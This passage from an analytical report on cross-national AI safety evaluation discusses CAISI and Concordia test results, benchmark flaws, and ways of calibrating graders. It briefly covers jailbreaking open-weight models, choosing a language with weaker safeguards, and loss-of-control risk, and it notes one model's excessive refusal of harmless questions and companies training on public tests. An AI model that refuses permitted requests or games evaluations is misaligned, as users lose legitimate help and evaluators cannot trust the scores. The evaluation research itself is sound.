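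Tests for catastrophic misuse should use the downloaded model, because a criminal can download it too. CAISI's results may even make open-weight models look safer than they are, since CAISI did not try to remove their refusals. But testing the downloaded model doesn't show what an ordinary customer in Shanghai gets from Z.ai's app. An index that covers harm to ordinary customers as well as catastrophic misuse needs to test the app too.

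The other limit is that all the American models in the DeepSeek report and in the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best governance grades. The results show that these two companies have better safeguards than DeepSeek and Z.ai, but not that American companies in general do, because CAISI did not run the same tests on models from xAI, Meta or Google.

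Test results can differ widely between models from the same country. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the American testing company Gray Swan, estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

### What Chinese testers found

A Chinese organisation running its own tests has less reason to favour American companies. In 2025, Concordia AI launched a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. According to its *10 key insights*, the platform follows models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores each model's dangerous abilities and safety separately, and calculates a risk index for each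 area.

In the results for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. They were also the only model families that always scored above 80 out of 100 when Concordia tried 31 kinds of jailbreak. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then improved in every area except loss of control. Loss-of-control risk rose most sharply in xAI's Grok, and biological risk in Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent.

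This is the best independent support for the top of the safety index, because the testers are Chinese and did not look at company policies. The evidence is still modest, because Concordia names six of the index's companies in its findings, and a random pick of two of the six would be Anthropic and OpenAI one time in 15.

In May 2026, Concordia AI published another report, on the first quarter of the year. It found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Version 2.0 of the platform came out in July at China's main AI conference. In August, Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

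Chinese researchers have also sorted leading Chinese and Western models into coloured zones for seven kinds of risk. Yellow is an early warning, and red means the developer should suspend work on the model or its release. In mid-2025 the researchers found no model in the red zone, but models have become far more capable since then.

Evaluators in different countries agree on many points. The British and Chinese testers both found that leading models match or exceed human experts on some biological tests, and UK AISI says this has been true of its own biology questions since 2024. CAISI and Concordia both found weak biological safeguards in open-weight models. They also agree on which two companies' models best resist jailbreaks.

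Concordia and CAISI differ on how much open weights matter in general. Concordia found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, except in biology, while CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak than the American ones. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. Concordia averaged over many developers, including closed ones with poor safeguards, while CAISI used the two strongest American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as its standard. Both findings can be true, and together they suggest that the important difference is between those two companies and everyone else.

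### Faults in the tests themselves

Benchmarks can be biased in the same ways as governance criteria. BBQ, one of the five parts of HELM Safety, tests for social prejudice. It gives the model three answers to choose from, so random guessing should score about 0.33. Google's model scored 0.00 and Mistral's 0.14. The scoring accepts only an exact match, so the models may have given sensible answers in the wrong format.

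Google's published HELM average leaves out a test on which Google scored zero, but Mistral's and DeepSeek's averages include their low scores on the same test. Counting the zero would lower Google's average from 0.87 to 0.70, below both DeepSeek's and Z.ai's. Leaving the test out for every company would put DeepSeek above Google, drop Z.ai to last place, and lower the correlation between the grades and the combined test ranking from 0.78 to 0.67.

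AIR-Bench also has a suspicious figure. Google's average of 0.77 is lower than its score in any of the benchmark's four groups of risks, which is impossible for an average. Those four scores average 0.83, and using that figure instead nearly removes the small Chinese lead on AIR-Bench but does not change the combined ranking.

Another problem is that AIR-Bench awards points only for refusing, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get full marks. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score of the eight models, 0.94, but scores only 0.46 on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The next lowest XSTest score is 0.75. Some of Z.ai's apparent safety may therefore be excessive caution. Chinese regulators anticipated this problem when they limited how often a model may refuse acceptable questions in the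 filing test.

These benchmarks also come mostly from Americans. Of the 45 institutions that developed TrustLLM, 38 are in the United States. Two American models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, mark the answers in four of the five parts of HELM Safety. If they gave higher marks to answers in the style of American models, Chinese companies would lose points unfairly. The results give little sign of this, since Alibaba has the highest HELM score and the Chinese companies tie with the American ones on TrustLLM.

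AIR-Bench comes closest to a shared standard. Its 314 categories of risk come from government rules in the European Union, the United States and China, and from the policies of AI companies. Including Chinese rules does not seem to have favoured Chinese models. Their largest lead is in content safety, the subject that Chinese regulators police most closely, but it is only 0.03, and it disappears if xAI is left out of the American group.

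However, a benchmark that combines everyone's rules also includes their local values, so an evaluator should apply the sorting test described earlier and keep only the categories where the harm is serious wherever it occurs.

### The language of the questions

The HELM Safety questions are in English, while Chinese companies prepare for a filing test in Chinese. A model may behave differently in the two languages. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English with 7%. The model was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have concluded that the company had hardly censored its model.

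Those questions were political, so the results don't show that refusals of dangerous requests vary as much, but they are a good reason to check. An English test would underrate the work of a Chinese company that had trained its model to refuse mainly in Chinese, and it could make an American company that had trained its model mainly in English look safer than it is.

For catastrophic misuse, the fairest solution is to test every model in several languages and count the worst result rather than the average, because an attacker can choose the language. If a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests in English and 60% in Chinese, its average is 79%, but an attacker with a translation tool can write in Chinese and be refused only 60% of the time. The rule treats both countries alike, since each company has to make its safeguards work in the other's language.

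Technical settings can matter as much as language. CAISI used the instructions Z.ai recommends for mathematics problems, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without them. CAISI deserves credit for doing this for a foreign company's model. Even so, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a benchmark of software attacks in CAISI's report and 24% on the same benchmark in the joint report with the British two weeks later. Graders should not read much into differences of two or three points.

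### Political questions on both sides

American tests of Chinese models include political items, as Chinese tests do. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI listed this among its key findings, alongside jailbreaking and hijacking. In China, the filing test marks a model down for violating "core socialist values".

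Mixing political questions into a safety test can give equally safe models different scores. For example, a test might have 80 questions about weapons and cyberattacks and 20 about Chinese politics, and an American and a Chinese model might each handle 72 of the 80 safely. If an American body writes the answer key, the American model might pass all 20 political questions and the Chinese model none, so they would score 92 and 72. With a Chinese answer key, the scores would be reversed.

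CAISI reports its political results separately, so a grader can easily leave them out of a safety score. The language surrounding CAISI's work is less neutral. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and CAISI's official tasks include assessing "adversary" AI systems. Such language is a reason to look closely at how CAISI chose its comparisons, but it doesn't make the 94% figure wrong. Other testers can check that figure, because anyone can download the DeepSeek model.

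Political control may also reach foreign users through products that don't look Chinese, but the evidence is mixed. *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line, and that Europeans could encounter it in chatbots without knowing the model was Chinese.

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model gave the official line that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model that other developers had created from it said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Whether the censorship carries over seems to depend on how a developer makes the new model, so a grader should test the product itself rather than infer its answers from the model it was made from.

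### What no model test can show

Even a perfect test would measure only one model at one point in time. Governance grades also cover what the company will do with its next model, and test results are weak evidence of that.

Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous. A careful company tests every model and holds back the dangerous ones, while a careless company releases everything. After three releases, there is a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that the careless company has released a dangerous model, so outsiders who test the models would probably see no difference between the companies. After ten releases, the chance is 40%. Good test results over a short period are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop a dangerous release. Judging that requires documents, inspections and evidence of past decisions, such as Z.ai's choice to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3.

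Outside testers also usually see a model only when it is ready for customers, and they cannot tell from it whether the company kept an earlier version under control, protected the weights from theft or listened to an engineer who wanted to delay the release.

Some harms don't appear on benchmarks. xAI and Google have the same HELM Safety score, 0.87, but reviewers failed xAI on current harms, largely because of the sexual images that people made with Grok. One reviewer of the safety index described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality". Companies can also raise their scores by training their models on public tests, without much change in how the models behave elsewhere. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and CAISI uses several private benchmarks of its own.

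Poor results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a model readily helps with a dangerous task, the company either failed to find the weakness or released the model anyway, and no policy document can make up for that. An evaluator could therefore cap a company's safety grade if its model fails badly, however good the paperwork is. Passing the tests would not answer the questions about governance, so Alibaba would keep its good marks for model behaviour but would still have to show who at the company could stop a release.

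## Choosing and calibrating the graders

Graders have to turn model test results, and everything else they know about a company, into a grade. Two graders can apply the same criterion to the same evidence and disagree because one is stricter, gives more weight to certain indicators, or knows more about the company's country. If such differences correlate with the graders' nationality, the grades are biased even when the criteria are sound.

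### How seven reviewers produce one grade

Four of the seven reviewers for the Summer 2026 safety index are machine-learning academics: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Sharon Li at Wisconsin-Madison, and Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger in Montreal. Of the other three, Robert Trager studies international governance at Oxford, Sneha Revanur runs a youth group called Encode that campaigns for AI regulation, and Yi Zeng works in Beijing. The Future of Life Institute says that the panel reflects "broad geographic diversity", but only one member works outside North America and Britain.

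Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise, so a domain grade may depend on a few opinions. If three people grade a domain and one changes a company's mark from F to C, the domain average rises by 0.67 points and the overall score by 0.11. That is larger than the 0.01-point gap that separated Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud.

Averages also hide disagreement, such as the panel's split over how to interpret the silence about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. All three companies got an F for governance, but some reviewers may have given higher grades, since two Fs and a C average 0.67, which is still an F. The panel needed a common rule for silence, such as the four-case rule for missing evidence, before it began grading.

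Adding a Chinese reviewer changes the scores little if the panel only averages its grades. If Zeng had graded every domain alongside all six colleagues and given Chinese companies a full point more than they did, those companies' overall scores would have risen by 0.14 points, about a seventh of the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Outsiders can't tell whether he was more generous or stricter than the others. A local expert can help more by explaining to the rest of the panel what a law or company document means before anyone grades.

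The reviewers also choose their own weights. If a company has an A for its legal structure and an F on each of the three whistleblowing indicators, a reviewer who weights the four governance indicators equally gives it 1.0, a D. A reviewer who gives legal structure as much weight as the other three combined gives it 2.0, a C.

The institute acknowledges that this discretion is in tension with consistency. Discretion is useful because an expert may notice that one failure makes a company's other safeguards useless. But reviewers could keep most of their freedom if they wrote down their weights before seeing any company's evidence and the institute published them. A reviewer who departed from the weights for one company would then have to explain why.

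Published weights also let readers check how much a ranking depends on them. If the summer edition's domain letters are converted into points and all six domains count equally, the American-owned companies lead the Chinese companies by 1.13 points. If current harms, where the two groups nearly tie, made up half the total and the other domains a tenth each, the lead would shrink to 0.72. Leaving out current harms would widen it to 1.33. People could reasonably prefer any of these weightings, and the American-owned companies lead under all of them.

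### Two coders and a measure of agreement

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use local knowledge on a large scale. A network of more than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators rates how 135 countries govern AI. Researchers in each country search sources in the original language, justify every score and archive the evidence. A regional supervisor or country coordinator looks for omissions, an independent reviewer checks the scoring, and a central team compares countries. When a rule is unclear, researchers can get an authoritative answer through a shared forum.

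An index of nine or 13 companies could use a smaller version:

1. Two coders score each company independently. One reads the company's working language and knows its country's law, and the other comes from elsewhere.
2. Both record the passage behind each score, with a translation.
3. The evaluator measures how well they agree, separately for each country.
4. The coders discuss their differences. A third person settles what remains and checks that companies elsewhere got the same treatment.
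5. The company sees the draft and the evidence, and may reply in its own language.

A local coder may know that the authorities rarely enforce a rule, or that a committee with a vague name can stop a release, while an outsider will ask for proof of things the local coder takes for granted. The transparency index already has two scorers for every indicator, but Wan and colleagues mention only one Chinese-speaking author, who annotated the Chinese documents. If the second scorer relied on those annotations, the scorers' agreement is weak evidence that the annotations were right.

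The simplest measure of agreement is the share of scores on which two coders match, but it flatters them when a company discloses little, because both will say "no" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two coders score an American company and a Chinese company on 50 indicators each.

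| | American company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 22 | 2 |
| Both say no | 20 | 42 |
| Only the first says yes | 4 | 3 |
| Only the second says yes | 4 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Each coder says yes to five of the Chinese company's 50 indicators, or 10%. By chance, they would both say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for an expected agreement of 82%. Their raw agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. At least one coder gives the company credit on eight indicators, but both do on only two. The evaluator should find out why before publishing the score, even though the raw agreement is higher than for the American company.

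The transparency index's scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, which gives a reassuring kappa of roughly 0.75. This estimate assumes that both scorers said yes 31% of the time, since the draft scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and that puts chance agreement at 57%. However, it covers all 13 companies together, so agreement about Alibaba and DeepSeek could be weaker.

A weighted kappa for letter grades counts an A and an F as a bigger disagreement than a B and a C. The Future of Life Institute could publish a measure like this for each domain without revealing anyone's grades.

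Comparing two coders' scores cannot reveal an error that both made, which is one reason to let companies reply. In the transparency index, companies clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points, the most of any company. The safety index's published method includes a survey before grading but no stage at which companies check a draft. A right of reply favours companies with staff to spare, so evaluators should be as ready to lower scores as to raise them when new evidence warrants it.

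### How anchoring vignettes work

Using local graders for each company can make a difference between graders look like a difference between companies, for example if a lenient person grades the Chinese companies and a strict one grades the American companies. Survey researchers have long faced the same problem, because people in different countries may mean different things by "some" or "a lot".

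King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a remedy called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several invented people on the same scale. Because everyone rates the same invented people, differences in those ratings show how differently respondents use the scale, and researchers can correct for this.

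In 2002 the team surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. It asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election and nothing similar had happened in China.

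The same people also rated five invented characters who lacked clean drinking water. The characters ranged from Alison, who supported an opposition candidate likely to win and fix the problem, to Moses, who could not vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence.

The correction reversed the ranking and put Mexico ahead. In a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education, an apparent Chinese lead of 0.67 standard deviations became a deficit of 0.36. The Chinese respondents had set a lower standard for what counted as having a say, and 40% of them rated their own say below that of Moses.

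Political influence has no objective measure, so King and colleagues also tried the method on eyesight, which an eye chart can test. People's own reports showed almost no difference between China and Slovakia. The chart showed that the Chinese had considerably worse vision, and the corrected reports showed the same. But the method can fail. In a later survey of people aged 50 and over in six countries, the corrected ratings of distance vision still put the countries in a different order from an eye test.

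The correction depends on two assumptions. Each person must use the scale the same way for themselves and for the invented characters, and everyone must understand each character the same way. The second assumption can easily fail. The team considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometres, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run five.

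### Calibrating a panel with three invented companies

Graders of AI companies could likewise grade invented companies along with the actual ones. For risk assessment, the evaluator might describe three:

- Hazel tests every model before release for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and an outside laboratory repeats the tests.
- Juniper runs the same tests before release, but no outsider checks them.
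- Larch tests only for help with cyberattacks.

The evaluator assigns them values of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0. A grader in Boston then marks all three plus an American company, and a grader in Beijing marks all three plus a Chinese company.

| | Assigned value | Boston grader | Beijing grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazel | 3.0 | C+ (2.3) | A- (3.7) |
| Juniper | 2.0 | D+ (1.3) | B- (2.7) |
| Larch | 1.0 | D- (0.7) | C- (1.7) |
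| American company | | C (2.0) | |
| Chinese company | | | C+ (2.3) |
| Corrected score | | 2.7 (B-) | 1.6 (D+) |

Before correction, the Chinese company leads by 2.3 to 2.0. On the Boston grader's scale, 2.0 is seven-tenths of the way from Juniper to Hazel, so the American company's corrected score is 2.7. On the Beijing grader's scale, 2.3 is six-tenths of the way from Larch to Juniper, so the Chinese company's corrected score is 1.6. If the strict grader had worked in Beijing and the lenient one in Boston, the correction would have helped the Chinese company instead.

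The companies' exact scores depend on the values the evaluator assigned to the three vignettes, but the order of the companies does not. King and colleagues' simplest method records only where a rating falls among the vignettes. It places the American company between Juniper and Hazel and the Chinese company between Larch and Juniper.

Grading the same invented companies in every edition would also show whether a panel had become stricter after its membership changed. But the company descriptions need testing first. "The company reports its results to the authorities" may suggest a demanding inspection to one grader and a formality to another, just as the long-distance runner suggested health to some people and madness to others.

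Vignettes correct for general strictness but not for prejudice against a country. To test for prejudice, the evaluator could write two versions of each description, one about a company in San Francisco and one about a company in Hangzhou, and give each grader one version at random. The text should specify the legal duties, so that graders don't have to guess them from the city. If the Hangzhou versions get lower marks on average, nationality is influencing the grades. Seven reviewers are too few for a reliable result from one description, so the evaluator would need many descriptions or extra graders.

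### Who sets the criteria

Even perfectly calibrated graders can measure only what an index's designers chose to include. Two recent indexes show what designers outside the West have chosen. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of an index led by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. The index's five equally weighted dimensions include labour and skills, inclusion, and governments' own use of AI, which the company indexes barely cover. It also scores binding rules above voluntary ones, whereas critics accuse the safety index of favouring voluntary self-governance.

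Yet much of its content would be familiar to EU policymakers. The designers started from human rights and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and based their list of unacceptable government uses of AI on the EU AI Act. They also give credit for the work of civil society groups, and that credit is hard to earn where the state restricts such groups.

Rich countries still do better on some of its main measures. Government frameworks in the policy areas were binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. A gap in favour of rich countries therefore does not prove that their own experts wrote the criteria.

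The other index comes from Beijing. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continues a project whose first edition, in February 2024, rated 14 countries. The issuing bodies include the Beijing institute that Zeng heads and a centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Outside China, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presented the index as the latest measure of AI governance.

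Both indexes rate countries, and Adams and colleagues state that theirs does not directly assess AI companies' conduct, so neither can show how Alibaba would compare with Anthropic under criteria written outside the West. A team in Beijing or Nairobi could find out by applying its own indicators and weights to the evidence the Future of Life Institute has already published.

### Local knowledge and independence

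The people who know a country's AI companies best often depend on its government or on the companies themselves. A scholar in Beijing who keeps up with every new rule may need official approval for a grant, a post or a trip abroad. Nothing suggests that pressure affected Zeng's grades, and the institute keeps individual grades secret, which gives him some protection because officials cannot tell who failed DeepSeek. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by contrast, thanks its researchers by name. This helps readers judge their expertise, but it could make a researcher in a repressive country more cautious.

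Graders outside China can also depend on the companies they grade. Kevin Klyman, a co-author of the transparency index, took a job at Google, one of the companies it scores, in October 2025, two months before the index came out. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, said they had settled the scores before he started, and had a co-author review his work. They also used Anthropic's Claude to search for evidence about six companies, including Anthropic, though people checked what it found.

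Governments pay for some of the indexes that rate governments. Canadian and American agencies funded the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, according to IDRC, a Canadian public body and one of the funders. Canadian and British agencies supported the second. Adeleke and colleagues say that governments had no part in deciding whether the index covered them.

An evaluator can ban graders from marking a company that pays them, but can't find a China expert with no ties to any government. Separating facts from judgements is more practical. The local coder would supply facts that others can check, such as the text of a rule or the powers of a committee, and a mixed panel would decide the grade. Another lawyer can test a statement about a law much more easily than a vague assurance that a company is trustworthy. Pairing coders who depend on different governments also makes it less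 likely that both will be under pressure to make the same mistake.

Test results are another kind of fact that one country could supply to another. AI Safety in China reported that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety, proposed exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results at the group's first meeting in March 2026. Under such an arrangement, a test by an approved laboratory in one country would count in the other.

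The group's four vice-chairs come from bodies close to the state, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This could help its results gain acceptance in China, but foreigners would have to rely on testers who answer to the Chinese government. Chinese users would have the same problem with CAISI, which is part of the US government.

Laboratories in both countries could build trust by downloading the same open-weight model and running the same test on it. They could measure how closely their results agree, as researchers do with two coders, recognise only the tests on which they agree, and keep repeating a random sample. As in the equivalence procedures for food and banking, they could accept each other's work on one subject and reject it on another, so recognising a Chinese test for biological risks would not mean accepting China's test questions on politics.

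The laboratories would also have to name the models. CAICT has so far kept models anonymous in its published benchmark results, and a grader can't credit a company for a result without knowing whose model produced it.
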